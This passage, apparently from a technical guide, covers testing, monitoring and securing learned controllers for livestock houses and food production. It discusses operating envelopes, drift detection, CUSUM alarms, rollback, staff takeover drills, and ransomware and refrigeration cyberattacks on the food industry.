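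### Simulation, injected faults and staged release

Simulation can test a controller against decades of recorded weather in an afternoon, including combinations of conditions too dangerous to try with live animals. But testing a controller in the simulator that trained it will not reveal that simulator's mistakes, so a second simulator built by other people is a useful check. Gui and colleagues moved maize policies between three crop simulators without retraining. In the hardest simulator, the transferred policies achieved only 33% to 48% of the improvement of a policy trained there, compared with 79% to 82% in the easiest. These figures do not measure the effect of crop physics alone, because the simulators also offered different actions and measurements, and some of the loss came from badly formatted answers. Even so, a controller that fails in a second simulator is not ready for a farm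 trial.

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Testers choose the faults from the hazard analysis. For example, they might freeze a temperature reading, add 3 °C to it, delay it by ten minutes, disconnect the network or jam a vent. They can run many of these tests in software first, then repeat them on real equipment in an empty house. They record whether the controller detected the fault, whether the fallback took over, and how long that took compared with the time to harm.

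The crop studies include small versions of this test. Kolluru and colleagues corrupted one colour band of the satellite images at a time. Replacing the band with zeros always harmed the model's performance more than replacing it with its average value, because zero was outside the expected input range. A farm controller can encounter the same fault when a broken thermometer sends 0 °C instead of an error message. Substituting an average would disrupt the controller less but could hide a real heatwave, so it is better to switch to the fallback when a safety-relevant reading is lost.

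In AgriManager, withholding the measurements of soil water and nutrients cut the language model's score from about 5.4 to 0.9, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the scripted reference scores 1. One of the three trained models did worse than doing nothing. A controller that loses these sensors should stop making decisions that depend on them.

Staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. A sensible order for a ventilation controller would be:

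1. Run it in shadow mode, where the software records its commands but the existing controller operates the fans.
2. Let it give advice that staff can compare with their own decisions.
3. Let it set targets within narrow bounds in one house, with a safety layer in place.
4. Widen the bounds and add houses, a few at a time.

Shadow mode is a safe but incomplete test. The existing controller keeps the house in good condition, so the trial doesn't show how the new one would respond to the effects of its own mistakes. Each stage should include the season that matters most, because a ventilation controller that has run only from October to April has not been tested in summer heat, its main hazard. The conditions for moving to the next stage or going back are easier to follow if the farm and supplier write them down before the trial begins. Installing an update on a few farms first also reduces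 the risk of a common-cause failure.

### Writing the operating envelope

The operating envelope turns test results into limits a farm can apply. Kolluru and colleagues end their study with a simple example. They advise using the crop-mapping model when the images match the local growing season, the site resembles the training area and the map uses the 10 merged classes. They advise against using it for off-season images or less common crops far from the training area, and against treating its ordinary confidence as a sign of quality.

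A controller's envelope needs more detail, because software or staff must be able to check each condition while the controller runs. For example, a limit should read "outdoor temperature up to 33 °C" rather than "normal summer weather". The table shows part of an invented envelope for a ventilation controller in broiler houses.

| Condition | Permitted range | Evidence | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
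| Outdoor temperature | −5 to 33 °C | Three years on four held-out farms | Existing staged rules take over |
| Age of birds | 14 to 42 days | Same field trials | Timed minimum ventilation for younger chicks |
| Number of birds | Up to 24,000 | Same field trials | Do not enable |
| Fan airflow | At least 85% of rated flow | Simulation, then fault injection in an empty house | Clean or repair the fans first |
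| Temperature probes | Two probes within 1 °C of each other | Fault injection | Fallback, and an alarm to the grower |
| Model version | The version tested | All of the above | Repeat the tests before use |

The evidence column separates field results from simulation so that readers can see which limits have weaker support. The temperature limit should be based on the conditions in which the controller was tested in the field. If the hottest day in the trials reached 33 °C, the supplier has no field evidence that the controller works at 38 °C, regardless of the simulation results.

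Setting a separate limit for each condition can permit untested combinations. The trials might have included 33 °C days and houses with 24,000 full-grown birds, but never both at once. The envelope should then exclude that combination, for example by lowering the temperature limit to 29 °C once the birds are more than 35 days old. Heat and humidity need a joint limit too.

A narrow operating envelope is no use if the controller leaves it every afternoon, because the fallback will then run the house during the most dangerous hours. Before release, the supplier can compare the envelope's limits with several years of local weather and count how often the controller would have to hand over to the fallback. If that would happen on 40 days a year, the farm needs to test the fallback as thoroughly as the controller.

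## Monitoring a controller in use

The most direct way to monitor a running controller would be to check how often its decisions turn out well, but in food production the results are often known too late to help. A grower learns at harvest whether the irrigation was right, a vet may confirm a disease only after it has spread, and a factory may discover contamination after it has sold the food.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how delays in receiving correct answers affect an accuracy check on a classifier of mental-health data. The check raised an alarm when the classifier's precision fell more than 5% below its starting level. When the answers arrived immediately, the alarm sounded soon after performance began to fall. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, it never sounded before the simulation ended. A flock of chickens could likewise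 be gone before an accuracy check detected a problem.

Outcomes can also mislead, because the model's own advice affects them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, raises this problem for medical AI, but it also occurs on farms. If a model warns that a cow is developing an udder infection and the farmer treats her early, she may never fall ill, and the correct warning will then look false in the records.

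### What to watch before the outcome arrives

Staff and software therefore have to rely on indirect signs of trouble, most of which appear sooner. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| What to watch | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Seconds to minutes | Readings that are wrong but plausible |
| Inputs against the operating envelope | Seconds to minutes | Changes that no sensor measures |
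| Disagreement with a physical model or second sensor | Minutes to days | Errors that both share |
| Safety-layer interventions | Days to weeks | Harms that the layer cannot detect |
| Sampled ground truth | Days to weeks | Rare failures |
| Final outcomes | Weeks to months | The cause of a bad result |

Sensor checks look for readings that are missing, frozen, impossible or changing too fast. Such errors are common. Marroco, Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and predicting water consumption in fattening pigs using autoregressive moving average*, analysed hourly records from six barns on a Spanish farm. About 7.5% of the drinking-water readings were errors, such as negative values or totals covering several hours, or nearly two bad readings per barn each day. The carbon dioxide sensor failed so often that they left it out of their model. A controller can ignore one bad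 reading and briefly keep using the last good value, but it needs a time limit after which it switches to the fallback, and that limit must be well below the time it would take for harm to occur.

Checking inputs against the operating envelope is simple when a sensor measures them. Values that people type in need a second check. For example, if a grower enters the wrong age for a flock, the software may be able to detect the error from how much the birds drink.

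A physical model can reveal a fault that every individual reading hides. Once a ventilated house reaches a steady temperature, the air leaving it carries away the birds' heat:

$$T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}}=\frac{Q}{\rho\,c\,F}$$

Here $F$ is the airflow in cubic metres a second, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the sealed-house calculation. If the birds give off 250,000 W and the fans move 100 m³ a second, the house should be about 2.1 °C warmer than the air entering it. If dirty shutters cut the airflow by 30%, the difference grows to 3.0 °C. The indoor temperature alone may look normal, because the controller can hold its target by running more fans until all of them are running. The formula leaves out the effects of walls and sunshine. Measurement error could also account for the extra 0.9 °C, since the temperature probes on the Spanish farm were accurate only to within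 0.5 °C and the comparison needs two of them.

Camera images can seldom be checked against a physical model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes treating disagreement between plausible versions of the fitted model as a warning sign. The method worked on image and healthcare data, but its detection rate varied between runs, and it may miss a mistake that all the versions share.

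The number of times the safety layer takes over is another useful signal. If it normally intervenes once a month, four or more interventions would happen by chance in only about 2% of months. Hot weather can also raise the count, so staff should compare it with months of similar weather. A count of zero is reassuring only if a technician has tested the layer recently.

Sampled ground truth means checking a small random selection of decisions by hand. A farmer might inspect 50 plants a week behind a weed sprayer that normally misjudges 5% of plants. If six or more errors trigger an investigation, a sprayer working normally will trigger one in about 4% of weeks. A sprayer whose error rate has risen to 15% will trigger one in 78% of weeks. The sample must include plants the sprayer left alone, or the farmer will never find a missed weed.

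Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses this with a test that compares the model's running average error with its normal level and limits the probability of a false alarm. Existing records can reduce the work of monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a hospital system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, compares them with an imaging model's predictions and refers disagreements to people. Slaughterhouse inspection records could be used to check a livestock controller in a similar way, although errors in the records would then look like errors in the controller.

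Final outcomes are needed to judge the whole system, but they come too late to protect the current flock. In *Impact of duration of cyclic heat stress exposure at different ages*, researchers moved one group of broilers from a climate-controlled barn to an open-sided one on day 36. Mortality in that group reached 66.7% in the sixth week, and most of those birds died or had to be removed within 24 hours of the move. A daily death count would have shown the losses only after most of them had occurred.

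### Testing for a shift in the inputs

Each reading can be within its permitted range while the overall pattern changes. Input-shift tests compare a batch of recent readings with a reference batch from a period when the controller worked well. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, estimate as

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\bar k_{\text{ref}}+\bar k_{\text{new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{cross}}$$

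The function $k$ measures how similar two readings are. Its average over all pairs within the reference batch, counting each reading's pairing with itself, is $\bar k_{\text{ref}}$, and $\bar k_{\text{new}}$ is the same average for the recent batch. The average over pairs with one reading from each batch is $\bar k_{\text{cross}}$. A usual choice for $k$ is

$$k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2s^2}$$

which equals 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $s$.

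If the reference batch has temperatures of 20 and 21 °C, the recent batch has 24 and 25 °C, and $s$ is 2 °C, the average similarity is 0.94 within each batch and 0.16 between them. The result is 0.94 + 0.94 − 2 × 0.16, or about 1.56. If the recent readings were also 20 and 21 °C, the result would be zero. The same formula works when each reading consists of many sensor values or a numerical summary of an image.

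The software tests whether the result is larger than chance would produce. It pools the readings from the two batches, then repeatedly reassigns them to the batches at random and recalculates the measure. If only 1% of the random assignments give a result at least as large as the original, that is good evidence of a shift. The test requires far more than four readings.

The test also assumes that readings are independent, which is rarely true on a farm. A night's temperatures will differ from a reference batch that covers whole days, so the test will raise an alarm every night. Cobb and Van Looveren note that people often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it slower to find real problems. Cobb and Van Looveren instead specify which conditions are allowed to change, such as the time of day or the weather, and test for differences those conditions cannot explain.

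A farm that tests many sensors separately will get some alarms by chance. With 22 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* monitored 22 inputs using a fixed threshold and got scattered alerts even before any drift began. The alerts did not follow the size of the drift, and tests on the three most important inputs found no shift. The paper's classifier still got worse, so an input test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that a controller still works.

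Monitoring can also raise false alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that tests on inputs do not need the true answers but may detect harmless shifts.

#### Shift detection in aerial images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested whether free monitoring software can detect shifts in aerial photographs. They trained three standard image classifiers on one collection, then tested them on pictures of the same kinds of scene from two others, AID and UCMerced, and accuracy fell in every case.

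| Classifier | Original collection → AID | Original collection → UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

Some of the detectors scored one image at a time. With a ResNet-18 classifier and the UCMerced dataset, they took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but were not very accurate. In pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they gave the unfamiliar image the higher warning score 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones. One of these detectors used only the classifier's own confidence and did about as well as most of the others. Such a detector offers poor protection against the confident errors that the crop-mapping model Prithvi made outside the growing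 season.

Other detectors compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with the original collection, and generally found the shift more often as the groups grew. The Cramér–von Mises test was already reliable with 16 images, while another detector needed much larger groups. The reported detection rate covers only shifted groups, so it does not show how often these detectors would raise a false alarm.

The timings also exclude the wait for enough images. A drone that takes a photograph every second collects 64 in about a minute, but a greenhouse camera that takes one an hour needs almost three days, so shortening the detector's calculation by a few milliseconds would make no difference there. The three collections also differed in location, camera and other respects, so the study cannot show how well the detectors would work when only the season changes.

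### Telling a normal season from a fault

Animals and crops change so quickly that last week's figures are often the wrong baseline. In the study by Marroco and colleagues, average water use rose from 2.35 to 8.05 litres a pig per day over a 15-week fattening period. If the rise were steady, water use would increase by 0.38 litres a week, or 16% in the first week. A blocked water line that cut use by 14% in the second week would keep it level with the week before, so the fault could go unnoticed. A comparison with pigs of the same age would show the shortfall.

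The comparison also has to allow for the time of day and the weather. On average, each pig drank 0.47 litres between 5 and 6 p.m. but much less at night. A pronounced morning peak in the hot months almost disappeared in the cold ones. The general calculation is

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-\mu(a,h,w)}{\sigma(a,h,w)}$$

where $y_t$ is the reading, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the normal average and standard deviation for animals of age $a$ at hour $h$ in weather $w$. For a crop, $a$ is the growth stage, not the calendar date, because two plantings a month apart can be at different stages on the same day.

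Marroco and colleagues predicted each hour's drinking from recent consumption, time of day, days of fattening, outside temperature and ammonia. Most readings from a batch not used to fit the model fell within its 95% prediction interval. But the model tended to underestimate the morning peak, perhaps because its training data included more winter batches than summer ones. A new farm may have only one or two summers of records, so its baseline will be least reliable in summer, when a ventilation failure does the most harm.

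Fixed limits have a similar problem. In the cage houses studied in *Assessing Temperature Distribution inside Commercial Stacked Cage Broiler Houses in Winter*, deaths increased with age and averaged 70 to 80 birds a day in the final period. An alarm set at 50 deaths a day would sound almost every day then, yet miss a serious problem among young chicks.

A slow fault can go undetected if the baseline updates every day. If fan output falls by 1% a week, for example, each week will always resemble the one before. The farm should keep a fixed baseline from a period when staff had checked the equipment, and replace it only after another inspection.

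Operators can compare a house with a neighbouring one that has animals of the same age and the same weather that day. The broiler-house trial in *Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate* used paired control and experimental buildings in this way. But if both houses run the same learned controller, a bad update may affect them equally. Leaving one house on the older controller avoids this.

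### Adding up small deviations

A fault such as dirty shutters may never produce one alarming reading. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations in the same direction:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the deviation from the seasonal baseline in standard deviations. Subtracting a small constant $k$ at each step keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the alarm sounds when the sum $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects downward shifts.

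In the broiler house, $z_t$ could be the daily gap between the measured temperature difference and the one the heat formula predicts. Comparing each gap with the normal gap for that house also removes any constant error in the probes. Suppose $k=0.5$, $h=5$ and the deviations over a week are 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.6. The sum runs 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.2, 4.7 and 5.8, so the alarm sounds on the seventh day. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have sounded, because no daily deviation exceeded 2.0.

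*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings before each method raises an alarm.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Simple three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster at finding small shifts and slightly slower at finding large ones, so a farm can run both. If the daily gap normally varies by 0.9 °C, the dirty shutters cause a shift of one standard deviation, and CUSUM would find it in about 10 days instead of 44. Because shutters get dirty gradually, the real delay would be longer.

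These figures assume independent readings, but hourly water intake is not independent, because one hour of high intake often follows another. Marroco and colleagues found no significant link between each of their model's errors and those in the following 24 hours, which makes the errors suitable for CUSUM. *The Comparison of Three Statistical Models for Syndromic Surveillance in Cattle* likewise applied CUSUM to the difference between observed and predicted milk yield rather than to the yield itself.

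The choice of measurement matters more than the choice of formula. *Performance of commercial growing-finishing pigs fed supplemental isoquinoline alkaloids* used CUSUM to track the feed pigs needed to gain weight, which gives one value per batch. With 15-week batches, collecting ten values from one barn takes almost three years.

### How many alarms a farm can answer

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny can still overwhelm the staff. If software checks a house every minute and 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, the daily number is

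$$1{,}440\times0.001=1.44$$

A company with 40 houses would get about 58 false alarms a day, or one every 25 minutes. A CUSUM test run once a day on one measurement in each house would give the company a false alarm about every 12 days.

In *Co-occurrence of sudden feeding behaviour deviations and welfare issue onsets*, Bus, de Mol and colleagues (2025) followed about 440 pigs and raised an alert whenever a pig's feeding fell outside a 95% prediction interval. If the intervals were accurate, each pig would trigger an alert on 5% of days for any given measure of feeding. The actual rate was about 7.7% for two measures and 14.5% for the other four. In a building with 110 pigs, the higher rate means about 16 alerts a day from a single measure.

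For the pigs as a whole, the alerts matched the start of health problems or heat stress no better than chance. The best match for any problem was 48.7%. Observers visited twice a week, so each health problem had a starting window of three or four days, and random alerts on 14.5% of days would put at least one alert in 37% to 47% of those windows. The alerts did better in some groups, matching up to 66.7% of lameness cases among pigs with certain feeding habits. A supplier that claims to detect half of all illnesses should also report how often its alarms sound for healthy animals.

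#### What waiting for confirmation costs

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm. It works very well if false readings are independent, but condensation on a probe can affect many readings in a row. The third column below is for the case where half of all false readings are followed by another.

| Rule, with a check each minute | False alarms over 40 houses, independent | False alarms over 40 houses, linked | Added delay | Added warming at 2 °C a minute |
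|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 58 a day | 29 a day | None | None |
| Two in a row | One every 17 days | 14 a day | 1 minute | 2 °C |
| Three in a row | One every 48 years | 7 a day | 2 minutes | 4 °C |
| Five in a row | Almost never | 2 a day | 4 minutes | 8 °C |
| Ten in a row | Almost never | One every 18 days | 9 minutes | 18 °C |

When errors are linked, the company needs ten readings to do what two would do if errors were independent. The warming figures are upper bounds, but waiting for the extra readings would still delay the response. In the earlier example of a sealed house, a grower ten minutes away restored ventilation about 18 minutes after the fans stopped. A ten-reading rule would extend that to 27 minutes, and a flock may start to die within 15 to 30 minutes. Pig houses also allow little time to respond, because heat and humidity rise rapidly after ventilation stops,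 according to simulations and case studies reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine*.

More probes can reduce false alarms without delaying the alarm. If an alarm requires any two of three independent probes to agree, the false-alarm rate per check is about $3p^2$, where $p$ is the rate for one probe. With $p$ at 0.1%, the 40 houses would get one false alarm every six days. The alarm would also still work if one probe failed. Long persistence rules are better suited to slow processes, such as field irrigation, where waiting an hour does little harm.

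### From alarm to fallback and back

Each alarm needs a response that the farm has chosen in advance. The table gives a possible plan for a livestock house.

| Signal | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer trips or a safety-relevant reading disappears | Starts the fallback at once | The person on duty answers a phone call, and a second person gets a call if nobody responds within three minutes |
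| Conditions leave the operating envelope | Starts the fallback at once | The person on duty checks that the fallback is coping |
| CUSUM or input-shift alarm | Keeps the controller within narrower limits | Staff inspect sensors and equipment within a day |
| Hand checks find too many errors | Limits the model to giving advice | The manager and supplier review the cases |

An urgent alarm must start the fallback without waiting for someone to answer the phone, because the call may go unanswered. A slow statistical alarm can wait until morning. If a farm sends both kinds of alarm to the same phone with the same sound, its staff will learn to ignore the urgent ones. Food processors also have a separate legal duty to monitor critical limits, the measured values that separate safe from unsafe food, and a drift test does not fulfil that duty.

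Staff should look for a broken sensor, a mechanical fault or sick animals before blaming the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists investigation, repairs to the data pipeline and retraining as possible responses to a monitoring alert. Retraining too early can make the problem worse. If a probe reads three degrees low and the supplier retrains on its readings, the new model will learn to run the house three degrees too warm and will keep doing so after somebody replaces the probe.

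After a repair, the controller can run in shadow mode until its commands look sensible again, and then a named person hands control back. Closer monitoring is worthwhile for the first few days afterwards in case the repair did not work. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a simple method, restarting CUSUM at $h/2$ instead of zero. The test then detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation after about 6 readings instead of 10, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

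### Updating the model

A retrained model needs its own period in shadow mode alongside the current one, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. Both models run under the same weather, so comparing their commands hour by hour quickly shows where the models themselves differ. Staff can then examine the largest differences, such as a cold night on which the new model commanded half as much ventilation. Agreement is less informative, because the two models may share an error.

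A company with 40 poultry houses might update two first, then eight, then the rest, with a full flock cycle between stages. The first two houses should differ in age and equipment. If the supplier retrained the model in winter, the company should keep some houses on the old version until the new one has run in hot weather.

Rolling back means restoring the previous version, and it only works if the farm has kept everything that version needs, including the model file, the code that prepares its inputs, its limits and its alarm baselines. A copy on the farm is useful when the internet connection is down. Technicians should practise the rollback in an empty house, because an update may have changed a data format or a sensor setting that the old version depends on.

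Rolling back to the previous version is not always safe. If the supplier retrained the model because new bird genetics had made the old version unreliable, the old version will still be unreliable. In that case, the farm should use the fallback until a working version is ready.

Retraining also relies on incomplete evidence. The records show only the results of commands that the controller gave, so if it never set a lower humidity, there are no data on what lower humidity would have done. And if the supplier counts every warning that was not followed by illness as an error, a correct warning that led to successful early treatment will be used to train the next model not to warn. Recording what staff did after each warning helps to prevent this.

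### Keeping people able to take over

A manual fallback is useful only if somebody can still operate it. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate in business, argues that food companies are losing this ability (*replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, Durham University, 2026). He says companies treat manual procedures as an expense and gradually abandon them, and staff stop training for overrides they aren't expected to perform. When the digital system fails, food can sit in a loaded truck because no one can approve its release. According to Alzuhair, manual intervention becomes necessary about 72 hours after a failure, but companies may no longer have paper procedures to follow.

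Alzuhair's main example is the 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS, which stopped processing even though the animals, workers and buildings were available. The case shows that a plant can depend on software to operate, but not that the workers had forgotten how to do the work, because a company may also stop to contain an attack or because it cannot trace its products. He adds that some Australian farmers managed to override the systems. He presents the 72-hour sequence as a stress test, not a prediction, and the article does not measure anyone's skill before and after automation.

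MIT CTL's *AI's supporting role in supply chains* reports that lights directing warehouse workers to the right shelf have reduced the need for expertise in picking and sorting, while returned orders still need human judgement. This supports the idea that people practise some skills less, but does not show how fast they lose them.

During the May 2024 solar storm, one Minnesota farmer had no manual setting on her planter, so practice at manual operation would not have helped her. A farm therefore needs to check separately whether its equipment has a manual mode and whether its staff can use it. Direct measurements of skill loss among people who work with learned controllers on farms are hard to find.

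A farm can test at little cost whether its staff could take over from the learned controller in time. In mild weather or an empty house, a supervisor switches off the controller without warning and times how long the person on duty takes to notice, choose the right settings and apply them. If the total is longer than the time to harm, the farm needs more training or more automatic protection. Everyone who covers nights and weekends should take a turn, and one drill should take place shortly before summer. A new employee who has only seen the learned controller run the house may need an experienced colleague to explain why the fans should run at all on a cold night.

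## Guarding against attack and misuse

Accidental faults in separate safeguards seldom coincide. If a ventilation controller and its temperature alarm each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. An attacker who can reach both over the same network can switch them off together and choose a hot afternoon, when ventilation is most needed. A backup that works well against breakdowns may therefore give no protection against an attack.

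### Types of attack

Loss of service means a controller stops or loses its data. The usual cause is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. False sensor data can make a controller do the wrong thing even though its software is intact. If training data is corrupted, the model learns a harmful pattern and later repeats it in use. A hijacked update delivers the attacker's software through the supplier's own update system, so one break-in can reach every customer. An attacker who gets into a remote-access system may need none of these methods, because the equipment will accept ordinary commands.

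| Attack | Record in food production |
|---|---|
| Loss of service | Several well-documented cases |
| Unauthorised commands | Supermarket refrigeration in 2026 |
| Hijacked update | Office and company systems in 2017, but no well-known case involving a farm or plant controller |
| False sensor data | Research demonstrations, with confirmed attacks hard to find |
| Corrupted training data | Research demonstrations, with confirmed attacks hard to find |

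In 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world and disabled computers at the snack company Mondelez, though the attackers needed no knowledge of food production.

Researchers have shown that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and that planted training examples can change how a model behaves. The lack of confirmed attacks on farms may partly reflect poor detection, since a farmer would probably blame a false reading on a broken sensor.

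Using the median of three probes protects a controller against one false reading. If two probes read 31.0 and 31.4 °C and a third falsely reads 15 °C, the average is 25.8 °C but the median is 31.0 °C. An attacker who controls two of the three can still move the median, so the probes should not all send their readings over one network.

A supplier that retrains its model on customers' records can guard against tampered data by limiting how much any one farm contributes and by testing each new model on records that never passed through customers' computers. If 200 farms contribute equally, one compromised farm supplies only 0.5% of the data. This makes an attack harder, but in some experiments a small share of bad examples was enough for an attack to succeed.

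### Ransomware at a meat company and on a dairy farm

On 30 May 2021, criminals attacked JBS, the world's largest meat supplier. CBS News' *JBS paid $11 million ransom after cyberattack* reports that the company had to stop slaughtering cattle at 13 plants. House Oversight Democrats (2021) wrote in a letter to JBS that all plants were running again by 3 June and that the FBI blamed REvil, a Russian ransomware group.

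JBS paid $11 million in Bitcoin, but the payment does not seem to have restarted the plants. The letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company restored operations from its own backups, and that its consultants kept negotiating in the meantime because its experts could not rule out a second attack. JBS USA says it shut down all its systems to contain the intrusion and lost less than one day's production. That figure covers global output, so it can be right even if some plants stood idle for longer.

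In the much smaller Swiss case, criminals encrypted a farmer's records and demanded 10,000 francs for them. The farmer, Vital Bircher, told the farming newspaper *Schweizer Bauer* that he had learned by text message that his milking robot had lost its connection to the computer (Bühlmann and Haldimann, 2024, *Nur das Nötigste auf Stall-PC*). The robot still recognised each cow and went on milking. Many accounts of the case are wrong. The title of Paganini's *Crooks took control of a cow milking robot*, for example, suggests that hackers operated the machine.

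Bircher refused to pay. According to NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* (2026), the attack happened in November 2023, and he recovered older records through a previous version of the software but not the recent insemination dates for his herd of more than 70 cows. Without those dates, he was late to notice that a pregnant cow was in trouble. Her calf had died before birth, and a vet had to put the cow down. The attack cost him about 6,000 francs, including the vet's bills and a new computer.

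The attack caused harm because a person lost information they needed for a decision. It did not make any machine dangerous, and an inspection of the robot would have found nothing wrong. A hazard analysis that covers only the commands a controller sends to equipment would miss this harm.

Nobody has a good count of such attacks on farms. Milking-equipment makers told *Schweizer Bauer* that this was an isolated case, while Paganini reports that the Swiss Farmers' Union knew of others but did not consider them widespread. One Swiss insurer had sold cyber cover to 101 farms over two years without a claim. Even if every farm had held the policy for the full two years, a claim rate of about 3% over that period could plausibly have produced no claims, so the record does not show that attacks are very rare.

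Larger companies remain regular targets. In July 2026, ransomware reached systems, including some related to production, at Fairlife, Coca-Cola's American dairy brand. According to the Associated Press's *Fairlife pauses US production after cyberattack breached milk brand’s systems* (2026), Coca-Cola took some operations offline and suspended US production, but said that product quality and safety were unaffected. The Canadian plants kept running.

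### Supermarket refrigerators in 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders reached internet-connected refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and changed their settings so that fridges and freezers heated up. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* puts the number of stores at 700. *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses* (2026), an early report, gives about 150 Intermarché stores, a figure the chain's owner later raised to 300.

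One manager in Normandy found freezers at 40 °C and threw away €3,000 worth of food. If every store had lost as much, the total would be about €2.1 million, which fits a press estimate of several million euros. *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that the heat also caused fires, as the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed to AFP.

None of the reports mentions machine learning, but any learned controller with the same remote access would be just as vulnerable. The intruders used the defrost cycle, a normal function that does harm only when it runs too long (in STPA's terms, a command held too long). A filter that checked commands against an approved list would have allowed the defrost command, but a simple thermostat in the heater's power supply could have stopped the heating.

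Danfoss, the Danish maker of the controllers, told AFP that most of the affected units were old models that no longer received security updates. Some newer ones were also affected because they ran outdated software, according to Alliancy's *Des frigos réglés à 50 °C dans des centaines de supermarchés* (2026). Danfoss had published fixes for some weaknesses from 2025, and in August 2026 the security company Claroty published an analysis of one model. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) cautions that no public evidence shows that the attackers used those weaknesses.

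The remedies did not reach every shop in Europe in time. *Les congélateurs des supermarchés à travers l'Europe ont été touchés* (2026) describes how freezers warmed up overnight a few weeks later in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg and Sweden. The Irish chain SuperValu reported trouble in 13 of its 223 stores, all with one type of refrigeration system. Investigators had not said who was responsible for either wave. Legal 500's *Cold Storage, Hot Targets* (2026) mentions speculation about Russian involvement in the French attack, but the only evidence offered is that the attack seemed sophisticated, and attacking old equipment with known weaknesses does not necessarily take much sophistication.

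This is the deliberate equivalent of the May 2024 geomagnetic storm, a common-cause failure that affected hundreds of sites through one shared dependence. A supermarket can throw away spoiled food, but a company with the same kind of remote access to 700 poultry houses would have far less time to react and could not replace its animals within a week.

### What stronger AI changes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete without help is growing fast. It measured this in a test environment, so the results do not show how often criminals attack farms or how often they succeed. Published reports do not attribute any of the food incidents above to AI.

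The main change for farms is probably economic. An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when

$$p\,R>C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the victim pays, $R$ the ransom and $C$ the cost of the attack. Suppose one farm in 20 would pay the 10,000 francs that Bircher's attackers wanted. The average return is then 500 francs a farm, which does not repay several days of a skilled person's time. If software cuts the cost to 50 francs, ordinary farms become worth attacking in large numbers. Those figures are invented, but they show why a farm should not rely on being too small to notice.

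Owners may also have less time to install a fix. Legal 500 warns that attackers increasingly use AI to combine known weaknesses. Suppliers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first, but a fix protects only the equipment it is installed on, and the oldest units in the French stores could not be updated.

Some defences work however capable the attacker's software is. For example, no program can change the setting of a thermostat with no network connection.

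### Four defences

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre led the work. The guidance is voluntary, and its worked example is a fictional industrial generator, so a farm or food plant has to adapt the guidance to its own equipment.

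#### Separate the networks

The first defence is to keep the equipment's network separate from the office, the household and the internet. Lely, a maker of milking robots, advises farmers to use the barn computer only for essential barn work, because opening a malicious email attachment there can give an attacker access to the herd records. DeLaval, a competitor, told *Schweizer Bauer* that it supplies a separate barn computer with its own network, router and firewall.

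CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the equipment's network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system never has standing access to the equipment. This suits a model that gives advice. A model on a remote server that sets targets is harder to accommodate because it has to send those targets back. The safest return route accepts as little as possible. In a greenhouse, the receiving device might accept only a heating target within fixed bounds and discard everything else. An attacker who took over the remote server could then choose a poor heating target but could not operate the boiler.

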